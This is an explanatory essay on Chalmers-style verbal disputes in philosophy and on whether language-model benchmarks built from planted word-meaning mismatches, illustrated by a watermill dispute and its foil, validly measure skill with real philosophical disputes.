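# How far planted terminological mismatches resemble real verbal disputes in philosophy

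## What is a verbal dispute, and how is one planted in a test?

A verbal dispute arises because the parties differ over what a word means, not over the matter they are discussing. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll 2021) opens with an example. Anna says that one billion is 10⁶, and Ben says that it is not. Anna is German and remembers her teacher warning that the English "billion" is not the German "Billion" (10¹²), but she mistakenly uses the English word to mean a million. Ben uses it for 10⁹. They agree that a million is 10⁶ and that 10⁹ is a different number. A substantive disagreement, by contrast, is about the matter itself and remains after the parties have cleared up any difference in word meaning.

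Anna and Ben will sort this out in a minute. Philosophers are interested in verbal disputes because they suspect the same fault in arguments that have run for centuries. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, lists free will, knowledge, justification, personhood and material composition among the debates that somebody has called verbal. If that is true of a debate, the debaters can stop, or argue about whatever disagreement is left.

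A language model that could reliably diagnose verbal disputes would be useful, and one way to test for this skill is to write disputes that contain a planted mismatch. The test writer gives the two sides different meanings for a chosen word and records that difference as the correct answer. A natural dispute is one that arose between real people and was not constructed for a test. What a good score on planted disputes shows about skill with natural ones depends first on what the answer key is supposed to record.

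### Chalmers's definition

Two parties dispute a sentence S when one accepts it and the other rejects it. According to the philosopher David Chalmers in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), their dispute is verbal when they disagree about the meaning of some term T in S, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. In Anna and Ben's dispute, S is "one billion is 10⁶" and T is "billion".

"In virtue of" has to mean more than "because of". If two people argue about a word and then contradict each other about everything out of annoyance, their later disputes are not verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed on what T means. Anna and Ben would, but two people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer would not, since they already mean the same thing by "murderer" and disagree about what happened.

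A dispute is wholly verbal if a difference over meaning accounts for all of it, and partly verbal if the parties also disagree about the matter itself. Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal.

Chalmers also separates narrowly from broadly verbal disputes. A dispute is narrowly verbal when the two parties use S to express different propositions and agree on the truth of both. This definition leaves out some disputes that seem verbal. Suppose Sue says something false that she sincerely believes. One person says she did not lie, and another says she did, because he wrongly takes any false statement to be a lie, though he would give this up on reflection. Arguably both use "lie" with its ordinary English meaning, so they express the same proposition and the second speaker is simply wrong. Yet they agree about what Sue said, what she believed and what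 she deserves. Chalmers calls such a dispute broadly verbal, and his definition covers it because the parties hold different beliefs about what "lie" means.

The broad notion is the practical one for writing a test. The test writer can state what each character takes a word to mean without first settling what the word meant, under the correct theory of language, when the character used it.

Koch reports two complaints about Chalmers's definition: that it presupposes speakers with opinions about the meanings of their own words, and that "in virtue of" is obscure or requires substantial theoretical commitments. One of several rival definitions, by the philosopher Carrie Jenkins, leaves out beliefs about meaning. It counts a dispute as merely verbal when the parties sincerely seem to disagree, do not disagree about the subject matter, and only appear to because they use some piece of language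 differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, builds on this with an example. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan insists on 69.8%. Aidan is talking about the Alaskan primary and Evan about the Hawaiian one, and both have their figures right. Neither has an unusual view of what "election" means. Miller counts the dispute as merely verbal, but Chalmers's definition covers it only if "meaning" includes what a phrase refers to on a particular occasion. Chalmers does allow something similar for "tall", which one speaker may use to mean tall for an academic and another to mean tall for a basketball player.

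Another boundary case concerns people who understand each other perfectly well. In an example from Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, two speakers argue over whether a burrito is a sandwich. Each knows how the other uses the word. They agree on what burritos are made of, and what remains at issue is what to call a sandwich. Kocurek labels this wholly verbal but not *merely* verbal, and keeps "merely" for misunderstandings, as when one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning the money kind, and another denies it, meaning the riverside. The burrito argument may also be a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers argue, often without saying so, about how a word ought to be used. (New York's tax authorities class burritos as sandwiches, so something can hang on it.)

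These differences of definition hardly matter for cases like "billion", on which all the accounts agree, but they affect how less clear cases are marked. Two careful test authors could label the pub argument differently, and a model could then lose a mark for an answer that is correct on another philosopher's account.

### The method of elimination

People often cannot say what they mean by a word, so comparing definitions is an unreliable way to find out whether a dispute is verbal. Chalmers proposes a method of elimination that does without them. For a dispute over S and a suspect term T, it goes as follows:

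1. Ban the use of T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the vocabulary that remains, over which the parties disagree non-verbally, and where this disagreement is part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with one exception.

The residual disagreement is whatever the parties still disagree about after a word is banned. Without the word "murderer", the parties to the Simpson dispute can still disagree about whether Simpson used a knife on his ex-wife. Anna and Ben have no residual disagreement once "billion" is banned.

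Step 2 depends on what counts as "part of". Under Chalmers's working test, disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead the parties to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. On its own, this test is too broad. Two people arguing over how to classify an object might disagree about whether scientific terms should follow whatever usage is most useful to science. Settling that would settle their argument, but only by fixing what the word should mean. Chalmers therefore excludes any S′ that bears on S through the meaning of T.

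If the dispute over S′ also looks verbal, the parties can repeat the method on the words in S′. Banning the obvious synonyms of T from the start saves time.

The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. Suppose a language's only moral word is "good". If its speakers ban that word, they can no longer state any moral disagreement, but it does not follow that they had none. The same problem arises in English, even though it has more words. Chalmers's slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, give the case of two people who dispute whether a mouse is conscious. If they give up "conscious", then "experience", then "what it is like to be a mouse", eventually neither can state their disagreement, yet most people would not conclude that it was about words. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock and suggests consciousness and certain normative concepts as examples. He thinks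 that disputants can rarely justify defending a dispute this way, and nobody should use this defence for a dispute about whether something is a car.

So when the parties fail to restate a dispute, that is evidence, but not proof, that it was verbal. Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic and admits it is partly circular, because step 2 requires somebody to recognise a non-verbal disagreement on sight. A model that can recite the three steps may still lack the judgement needed to apply them.

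Disputes over questions of the form "What is X?" allow a special version, the subscript gambit. Suppose one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. The parties give up the word "freedom" and call the first ability "freedom₁" and the second "freedom₂". The test is whether they still disagree about anything they can state in the new terms. If one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other does not, they have found a better question than the one they started with. But they may agree that freedom₁ brings a watered-down sort of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if anyone had it. In that case, Chalmers says, their disagreement over the nature of freedom looks merely verbal.

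Once the parties agree about everything else, it is hard to see why it would matter which of the two *is* freedom, even if one party insists that they still disagree about it. If the question is which sense fits ordinary English, linguists and sociologists can find out.

Run backwards, the subscript gambit is a recipe for writing a verbal dispute. The author starts with two stipulated senses and deletes the subscripts.

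### How much the dialogue should give away

Teachers of critical thinking have long written such items. The University of Hong Kong's online tutorial *Verbal disputes* has two teachers arguing over whether Cindy or Betty is the best student in the class. One says Betty, because she has more A grades, and the other says Cindy, because her average is higher. This is a good example for a student new to the idea, but each teacher states a definition while arguing, so the reader only has to notice that there are two definitions.

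Current models generally do well when a text gives them a definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave models 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt assigns a new meaning to a word. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. These items were not disputes, but the results suggest that, for the strongest models, an item like the one about Cindy and Betty will mostly test reading comprehension.

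Anna's and Ben's two lines have the opposite fault, because without Knoll's account of the English lesson, no reader could tell whether Anna misuses a word or is bad at powers of ten. The dialogue in a usable item has to let a reader work out both meanings without any speaker stating either one.

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) gives the most explicit published procedure for something close to this. It studies meetings that end in apparent agreement while the participants have different things in mind. In its opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch. The lead means an old codebase written in Lua Torch, but the engineer prepares for the modern PyTorch, and the handoff fails a week later.

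A language model, GPT-5.4, generates the dataset in two stages. It first invents two participants, with public roles, private priorities and unstated assumptions, and two to four mismatches between them. For each mismatch, it records the shared phrase, what each participant understands by it, and why neither would notice the difference. At least one mismatch in every dialogue must concern a term that the two use for different things. In the second stage, the model writes the conversation. The speakers may use only the shared phrase aloud, and anything more specific goes into private thoughts that the test-taker never sees. A judging model scores the output of each stage, sends failures back once, and discards those that fail again.

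The results show that performance depends heavily on how much the dialogue reveals. The models under test had to write multiple-choice questions that the two participants, played by another model, would answer differently. They were scored from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that hit a planted mismatch with the share of mismatches it found. GPT-5.4, the best of nine existing models, scored 49.5 when given only the transcript and public roles, and 82.0 when also given the participants' private priorities and assumptions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the task depends on inferring private perspectives. It does, but some of their transcripts might not contain enough information for even a skilled human to infer them.

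They plant false agreement, which Koch calls merely verbal agreement and treats as the mirror image of the merely verbal dispute. To plant a dispute with the same procedure, the test's author has to choose the two meanings so that, given the facts of the case, the contested sentence is true on one and false on the other.

### A planted dispute and its foil

A subject with no philosophical history will do best, say a village watermill that volunteers have been repairing.

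An ordinary word with a private sense makes a better planted term than an invented word. Wu and Xiao fixed the type of each term before generating any text, then asked models questions with the definitions withheld. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, against 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual meaning. A familiar word does not put readers on guard the way an invented one does, and the same is true of people who talk past each other. In a dispute about a mill, "working" is a safer term than "restored", which is a natural choice but carries praise, so the characters would soon be arguing about what restorers ought to do.

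Ines and Rolf each have a private definition of "working". Ines says a mill is working when water drives its stones, while Rolf says it is working when it grinds for paying customers. People use the word in both ways, so neither character needs to be confused or foreign.

Ines and Rolf agree on the facts. Since April, water has driven the mill's stones every Saturday. The mill has never sold any flour, and the barley meal goes to a neighbour's hens. Both hope that the mill will sell flour one day, and both are glad that visitors can watch it in the meantime. The test's author has to specify these attitudes too, or Ines and Rolf may still disagree about what the mill is *for*, a disagreement that the answer key does not mention.

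In the dialogue, Ines tells the committee that the mill is working again and that the stones ran for two hours on Saturday. "It isn't working," says Rolf. "Not one bag has gone to a shop." Ines agrees that no shop has had any, but says forty people watched it grind barley. Rolf says he was one of them and that the hens ate the barley, but he still says the mill isn't working.

Neither of them defines anything, so the evidence is in what they concede. Rolf grants the grinding but repeats his denial, and Ines grants that there have been no sales but does not withdraw her claim.

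In the answer key, the author records that the dispute is wholly verbal and lists the disputed term ("working"), its two definitions, and the result of eliminating the term. When "working", "running" and "operating" are banned, both sides say that water drives the stones and that the mill sells nothing, so no disagreement is left.

A model that answered "verbal" every time would get full marks on a set made up entirely of such items, so the set also needs foils. A foil is a test item that looks like a verbal dispute but is substantive, or the reverse. Knoll shows how to make one without changing the contested sentence. Ada says that the pope is a bachelor and Bertie says that he is not. If by "bachelor" Ada means an unmarried man and Bertie means an unmarried man who is free to marry, their dispute is verbal. If both mean an unmarried man and Bertie believes that the pope has a wife, their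 dispute is substantive. Chalmers makes the general point that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is disputing it and what else they agree about.

We can treat the mill example the same way. Ines again reports that the mill is working and that the stones ran for two hours on Saturday. Rolf says it isn't working, because the electric motor under the floor was turning the stones. Ines replies that the volunteers took the motor out in March, but Rolf says he heard it humming. This time, both use "working" to mean that water drives the stones. If they couldn't use the word, they would still disagree about whether water drove the stones on Saturday. The answer key therefore labels the dispute "substantive" and lists this as the residual disagreement.

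### What to ask the model, and why authors plant the answer

The simplest task is detection, in which the model reads the exchange and says whether the dispute is verbal. If half the items are foils, guessing earns 50%. The model may also have to name the responsible term, which an examiner can check against the key. The hardest task is to restate the dispute without the term. For the foil, a correct restatement is that Ines and Rolf disagree about what drove the stones. For the planted dispute, the correct response is that no disagreement remains, but a model that always tries to give an answer may invent one. A restatement can be worded in many ways, so a person or another model has to mark it, and this marking is less certain than checking an answer against the key.

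That certainty is the main attraction of planting. The alternative is to collect disagreements that nobody designed and work out afterwards which were verbal, as Allen and Groth (2025) did in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*. They had nine language models judge 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, against the matching Wikipedia summaries. When a model rejected a statement, a second model read its reasoning and decided whether the objection was really about the meaning of a word. One model denied that chocolate is made from sugar, reasoning that sugar is an addition and not a primary ingredient. The models raised such objections to 9.7% of the statements on average, with individual models ranging from 4% to 26.4%.

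But nobody knows how many of those verdicts are right. Allen and Groth acknowledge that the judging model may be unreliable and may have mistaken other errors for disagreements about meaning. They propose a benchmark with human annotators, measures of how far the annotators agree, and clear negative examples. That would cost money, and the answer key would still be a set of opinions. A planted dispute like the one about the mill doesn't need annotators to establish what Rolf means by "working", because its writer already knows.

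Liu and colleagues give the same reason for planting their mismatches before writing any dialogue: nobody can recover the full set of hidden disagreements from a natural transcript. But they found that writing the dialogue can introduce further mismatches that nobody planned, and they leave these out of the score. Wu and Xiao had two models check samples of 20 questions against the sources. Both models supported the stored answer on 18 of the questions about designed vocabulary, 13 of those about real contracts, and only 3 of those about the jargon of Reddit communities. The answer key was much more reliable for designed material but still not perfect, so someone other than the author has to check that the text expresses what the author intended.

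There are four reasons to suspect that skill with the mill dispute would not carry over to a dispute about free will. First, the mill dispute involves one word, whereas philosophers may differ a little over "free", "choice", "responsible" and "could have done otherwise" all at once. Second, the mill dispute is purely verbal. Real disputes may usually be only partly verbal, as this one would be if Rolf held his own definition *and* believed in the hidden motor. Third, Ines and Rolf each apply a fixed sense that their author wrote down, while real disputants may be unable to say what they mean, or may know quite well that they mean different things and keep arguing anyway. Fourth, nobody has published a solution to the mill dispute. Philosophers' familiar examples, such as William James's squirrel and the status of Pluto, have published solutions, so a model that gets them right may only be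 recalling those solutions.

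## What must hold for a score on planted disputes to carry over to real ones?

Suppose a model correctly labels 180 of 200 items like the mill dispute and its foil. Its score of 90% describes its performance on those 200 dialogues. To conclude that the model is good at recognising verbal disputes, we must assume that its skill extends from mills to free will and knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as capabilities.

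Exam designers, who have worked on this problem for much longer than AI researchers, call the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures "construct validity". Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. The same 180 marks could therefore be good evidence that a model can spot an ambiguous word in a short dialogue but poor evidence that it can tell whether philosophers are talking past each other.

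### The steps from a score to an ability

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, treats the interpretation of a score as an argument whose steps each need support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this approach to machine learning and borrow Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge with several spans, because the whole inference can fail if one step does.

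Scoring a one-word verdict is easy as long as the answer key is right, but mistakes in the key matter more as models improve. If one answer in ten in the key were wrong, as Wu and Xiao's check of their designed vocabulary might suggest, a perfect judge of verbal disputes would score only about 90%, and nobody could tell it from an imperfect judge with the same score.

Generalisation goes from these 200 items to all the items that the same recipe could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the observed error rate as

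R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's verdict on item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. With 20 mistakes in 200 items, R̂ is 0.1. What we want to know is the expected error R(f), the average over everything the recipe could produce. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the items played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them.

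A score of 90% on 200 independent items has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. But a planted dispute and its foil share characters, setting and most of their wording, so their results may not be independent. In the worst case, 100 such pairs provide no more information than 100 single items, and the margin grows to about 6 points.

Writing more items shrinks that margin, but only for items of this kind. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* explains Kane's distinction between the "universe of generalisation", which is the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, and the "target domain", which is the larger set of all possible tasks that call on the trait. Items about village mills belong to the universe of generalisation, but philosophers' arguments about personhood belong only to the target domain, so applying the score to them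 requires extrapolation.

A high score on planted disputes leaves accuracy on real ones largely undetermined if few real disputes resemble the planted items and foils. Let w be the share that do, a₁ the model's accuracy on those, and a₂ its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy on real disputes is then wa₁ + (1 − w)a₂. If w were 10% and a₁ were 90%, the similar disputes would contribute 9 percentage points, and the total could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on a₂, which the planted test did not measure.

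Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this step into two questions. The first, which they call extrapolation, is whether results hold up on other data sets, and experiments can settle it. The second, conceptualisation, is whether the task captures the ability at all, which depends more on argument. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard measure of progress in image recognition. It allows each photograph only one correct label, although by one estimate about 20% of them have several plausible ones. An answer key that offers only "verbal" and "substantive" has the same defect, since both labels partly fit a dispute that is partly verbal.

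The implications step goes from the ability to a decision, such as advising two philosophers to drop their argument. This step can fail even when the other steps hold, if wholly verbal disputes are much rarer in real life than in the test.

### Two threats to validity

Messick describes two main threats to construct validity and thinks every assessment has both. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores depend on something besides that ability. This can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge contains so much text that poor readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy. Messick's examples are unintended clues in the wording of an item and material that some candidates already know, such as a sight-reading piece that a musician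 has practised.

Three of the suspected differences between the mill and free will come from what the planted items leave out. They omit diffuse divergence, where the difference in meaning is spread over several connected words. They also omit disputes that are only partly verbal, and disputants who cannot define their words or who knowingly talk past each other. A model could handle all of these poorly and still judge every planted item like the mill correctly.

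Philosophers' own examples are famous, which makes them easier for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. This affects scores on real disputes more than scores on planted ones, so it complicates checking a planted test against real cases. If the real cases are James's squirrel and the status of Pluto, the two scores may agree only because the model worked out the answers to the planted disputes and remembered the answers to the real ones.

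Planted items can also contain irrelevant cues, which let a model answer correctly without using the ability being tested. If every verbal item depends on a single word, a model can look for the word that both speakers keep repeating. The cue in the mill pair is subtler, because Ines and Rolf contradict each other about a fact (whether the motor was still there) only in the foil. A model would get both items right by answering "substantive" whenever the speakers contradict each other about anything besides the contested sentence.

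The shortcut is not obviously cheating, because Chalmers's method of elimination also looks for another disagreement. But his method requires that disagreement to be part of the dispute, and the shortcut doesn't check this. Suppose that in the planted dispute Ines also says forty people watched the barley being ground, and Rolf says it was fifty. The shortcut now gives "substantive", which is wrong, because whether the mill is "working" doesn't depend on the size of the crowd. A test set without such irrelevant disagreements would not distinguish the shortcut from Chalmers's method.

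Messick admits that it is tricky to decide what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teachers' standards include it in a broader ability called mathematical power. Similarly, skill in close reading is irrelevant to whether a model grasps what a verbal dispute is, but essential to whether it can find one in a journal article.

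### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Many other tests have the same weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, narrowed these with a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, and had the experts answer a fixed set of questions about each remaining benchmark.

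Of the benchmarks reviewed, 40.7% used constructed tasks and 28.5% used nothing else, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of the reviewers' examples of a constructed task closely resembles a planted dispute. The model reads fictional conversations and answers questions about what each participant believes.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the evidence that extrapolation most needs. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. A definition of "verbal dispute" would be contested too, since Chalmers, Jenkins and others disagree about what counts as one.

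These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

Several of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations apply directly to planted disputes. One is to measure only the ability in question by testing incidental skills separately. Someone testing a model on the mill dispute could first ask what Ines and Rolf each concede. If the model gets that wrong, a wrong verdict on the dispute may come from misreading the case.

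Another is to choose items that represent the whole range of the task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's results on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Planting a dispute involves a similar choice, because the writer picks two definitions that give clearly different answers in a case where everybody agrees on the facts. Nearly half of the benchmarks (47.5%) generated synthetic examples to increase their size, and Bean and colleagues warn that these, too, may be unrepresentative. Generating thousands of variations on one planted dispute would not add other kinds of dispute to the test.

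They also recommend guarding against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test item, or a close variant with its answer. The precautions include keeping some items unpublished and checking whether the source material was already in common training data. This check matters even for new disputes if a language model wrote them, because the model may have adapted an old example.

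Finally, they ask authors to say which parts of an ability a test leaves out, and to measure the ability's components separately. For verbal disputes, this would mean separate scores for one-word, diffuse and partly verbal cases. A single score of 90% could hide a complete failure on any kind of dispute that was rare in the test.

### If few real disputes are wholly verbal

Half the items in a typical planted test are verbal disputes, but the proportion among real disputes is different. This difference alone can change how likely a verdict is to be correct.

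If a detector is right on 90% of verbal items and 90% of substantive ones, then 90% of its "verbal" verdicts are correct in a balanced test. Suppose the same detector is given 1,000 real disputes, of which 5% are wholly verbal, and is as accurate on them as it was in the test. The 5% is an illustrative assumption, not a survey result.

| | Verdict "verbal" | Verdict "substantive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
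| Wholly verbal | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Substantive | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 "verbal" verdicts, or about 32%, are correct. If p is the share of disputes that are wholly verbal, the share of this detector's "verbal" verdicts that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). That gives 69% when p is 20% and only 8% when p is 1%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because the detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 disputes correctly, while a program that always answered "substantive" would classify 950 correctly.

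At p = 5%, the detector's error rate on substantive disputes would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for nine in ten of its "verbal" verdicts to be correct. A small test cannot confirm a rate that low. A model that made no mistakes on 100 foils might still have a true error rate of 3%, and then only 61% of its "verbal" verdicts would be correct.

Partly verbal disputes could further lower the share of "verbal" verdicts that are correct, since the table counts every dispute that is not wholly verbal as substantive. If 400 of those 950 disputes are partly verbal, and the detector, which was not tested on any, labels half of them "verbal", it would give 300 "verbal" verdicts, of which only 45 (15%) would be correct.

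Allen and Groth's 9.7% cannot replace the assumed 5%, since it counts a model's unchecked verdicts on database entries.

But people seldom pick disputes at random. Someone who consults a model about an argument probably already suspects that it is verbal, and if half of such suspicions were correct, 90% of the "verbal" verdicts would again be correct. Even when only 5% of disputes are verbal, the detector produces a useful shortlist. A philosopher who applied the method of elimination to the 140 flagged disputes would find 45 of the 50 verbal ones without examining the other 860. The same score can therefore justify using a model to suggest candidates, but not to settle a debate.

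### Planted and natural faults in other fields

The base-rate example assumed that accuracy on planted cases carries over to real ones. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from outside philosophy, and even the nearest direct comparison is about misunderstandings in meetings.

The largest gap is in programming. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave seven language models the outline of a Python class, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it, and had them write the rest. The 100 classes from ClassEval had been invented for testing, and another 400 came from real open-source projects. The models passed 84% to 88% of the automated tests on the invented classes and 25% to 34% on the real ones.

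Half of the real classes came from projects that began after the models' training data ended, and half came from an older collection that the models had probably seen in part. Results for the two halves differed negligibly, so familiarity does not seem to explain much.

The newest of these models date from August 2025, so the absolute figures are old. The comparison also has flaws, some of which Rahman and colleagues examined. The automated tests exercised 93.2% of the branches in the invented code but only 58.7% in the real code. The tests for the invented classes were simple checks of values, while those for the real classes were complicated checks of types. The gap in the models' performance remained large after statistical adjustment for test coverage and for how heavily a class relied on other code. But none of the models could see the rest of the project that a real class belonged to,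 and no adjustment could remove that handicap.

The invented classes were also not planted faults. The study compares work invented for a test with work that somebody needed done. It still bears on planted disputes because it shows how large such a difference can be, and because the missing project has a counterpart in philosophy. A page from an article on free will may rely on decades of earlier articles, some of which fix what its author means by "could have done otherwise". If a model misjudges that page, the reason may be that it didn't have those articles. So a lower score on natural disputes than on planted ones would not show on its own that the planted ones were too easy, because the natural ones might be unfairly hard.

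Even when scores really fall, the ranking of models can stay the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet by its original method, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same ranking. In another study, 16 models kept almost the same order when they were moved to different image-recognition tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how good any model is.

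This suggests that planted tests might rank models correctly even if their scores were far too high. But the two sets of photographs were similar, and planted and real disputes may differ more. If recognizing diffuse divergence takes a different skill from spotting an ambiguous word, a model could outperform others on a planted dispute like the one about the mill but do worse than them on a real one like free will.

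The best case for planting comes from proofreading. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, wanted a benchmark of errors in Chinese professional writing and first tried to collect natural ones. They ran three commercial proofreading products over 4 million characters of text and checked more than 16,000 suggestions by hand. Professional texts averaged only 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, because editors had already removed most of them. Online forum posts had 13.62, but they were informal and often had no authoritative correct version. The natural errors were also a skewed sample, mainly word-level mistakes that the products could find.

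Natural verbal disputes would raise similar difficulties. They may be scarce, experts may disagree about the right diagnosis, and a collection will favour the kinds its collectors know how to recognise, so it need not be representative.

Kai and colleagues therefore planted errors in clean professional texts. They used a language model to generate most types of error but wrote the grammatical ones by hand, because the model's were hard to control. To check whether the planted errors seemed realistic, they showed two annotators 200 planted errors and 200 real ones, with equal numbers of each type, and asked whether each error looked natural or artificial. Each annotator judged 71.5% of the planted errors natural. One judged 89.5% of the real errors natural, and the other 79.5%.

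The planted errors looked somewhat less natural than the real ones, but the annotators were poor at telling them apart. If "artificial" is the right answer for a planted error and "natural" for a real one, they were right 59% and 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Planting disputes that philosophers found as hard to tell from real ones would be an achievement. But these ratings only measure how natural an error looks, and two errors can look equally natural even if one is much easier to correct.

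An experiment on arithmetic shows why that matters. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small language models to notice and fix their own mistakes. They studied the errors models like these make in four-digit multiplication, such as a dropped carry or a wrong digit, and wrote a program to produce similar ones. They then trained the models on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step.

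The planted errors closely matched the natural ones. For each model, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with natural errors and ran their program 10,000 times at the point where each solution went wrong. In 95% to 99% of cases, the program produced exactly the same error at least once. Yet the training carried over poorly to natural errors. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for natural ones.

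Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on context. Their program placed errors at random, whereas a model presumably makes errors at the steps that are hard for it, and those steps may be just as hard when it checks its work.

Something similar may be true of verbal disputes. Anna and Ben will clear up what they mean by "billion" in a minute, leaving no dispute to collect. When a dispute lasts for years, the disputants and most of their readers have missed the difference in meaning, if there is one. Planted disputes haven't been filtered in this way, so one could contain the same words as a real dispute, with the same two definitions, and still be easier to diagnose.

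Wu and colleagues also tried having language models write more realistic errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake. Anyone using a language model to write disputes for a test should watch for the equivalent, a character who explains what she means by "working".

The parallel is loose in other respects. The three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the experiment tested whether training on planted errors helps with natural ones. A model that diagnoses a philosophical dispute is judging other people's words and may not have trained on planted disputes at all. The experiment is still a reason for test authors not to assume that planted disputes are as hard to detect as real ones just because they contain the same kinds of confusion.

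## Is the divergence in real disputes confined to one word?

The mill dispute ends as soon as Ines and Rolf give up the word "working". It fits Chalmers's definition well, because the definition requires some term T whose disputed meaning explains the whole argument. Chalmers kept that wording when he revised his article for a book. T can be a phrase, such as "go round", but there is only one T.

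The dispute about free will is harder to trace to one expression. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Critics have long suspected that the two sides mean different things by "free will".

### Free will without the words "free will"

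If a compatibilist and an incompatibilist stop using the words "free will", what remains of their dispute depends on who they are. Chalmers names some pairs in a footnote, including P. F. Strawson and his son Galen, who might still disagree about whether determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. That dispute would be substantive, at least if they mean the same thing by "moral responsibility".

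J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, on the other hand, might both accept that determinism leaves room for some moral responsibility, but not for the higher degree at which people deserve retributive punishment. If they also agreed about everything else of this kind, they would differ only over how much responsibility the words "free will" imply.

For John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, the underlying issue is more likely to be whether a person could have done otherwise. Some philosophers, perhaps Kantians, might say that no word is more basic than "free".

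The answer key would therefore need a different entry on "Free will is compatible with determinism" for each pair of philosophers. Chalmers offers these diagnoses tentatively and does not go through the philosophers' texts, so they are not an answer key. But they show that a fair test of whether "the free will debate" is verbal must specify which philosophers' debate is meant.

The dispute can also move from word to word. Suppose Clara, a compatibilist, and Ivan, an incompatibilist, stop using "free will" and argue instead about whether a thief is responsible. Clara uses "responsible" to mean that criticism might improve him, while Ivan uses it to mean that he deserves to be punished. They then ban "responsible" too and argue about "deserve". Clara thinks a thief deserves whatever penalty fair rules lay down, but Ivan thinks he deserves it only if his suffering would be good in itself. They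 also disagree about whether he could have done otherwise. Clara takes this to mean that he would have if he had chosen to, while Ivan takes it to mean that he could have with exactly the same past and laws of nature.

Once Clara and Ivan have banned all four expressions, they may agree about everything. Both may say that under determinism the thief would have acted differently if he had chosen to, that he could not have acted differently given the same past and laws of nature, that a penalty could still be fair, and that his suffering would not be good in itself. In that case their dispute was wholly verbal, but they had to ban more than one expression to find this out.

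Banning synonyms at the start would avoid some of this work, but Chalmers warns that parties sometimes disagree about which words are synonyms. Ivan, but not Clara, might regard "could have done otherwise" as a synonym for "free".

### Where repeated elimination stops

Or Clara and Ivan might still disagree about whether the thief's suffering would be good. They could ban "good" too, but they would then have few moral words left to use.

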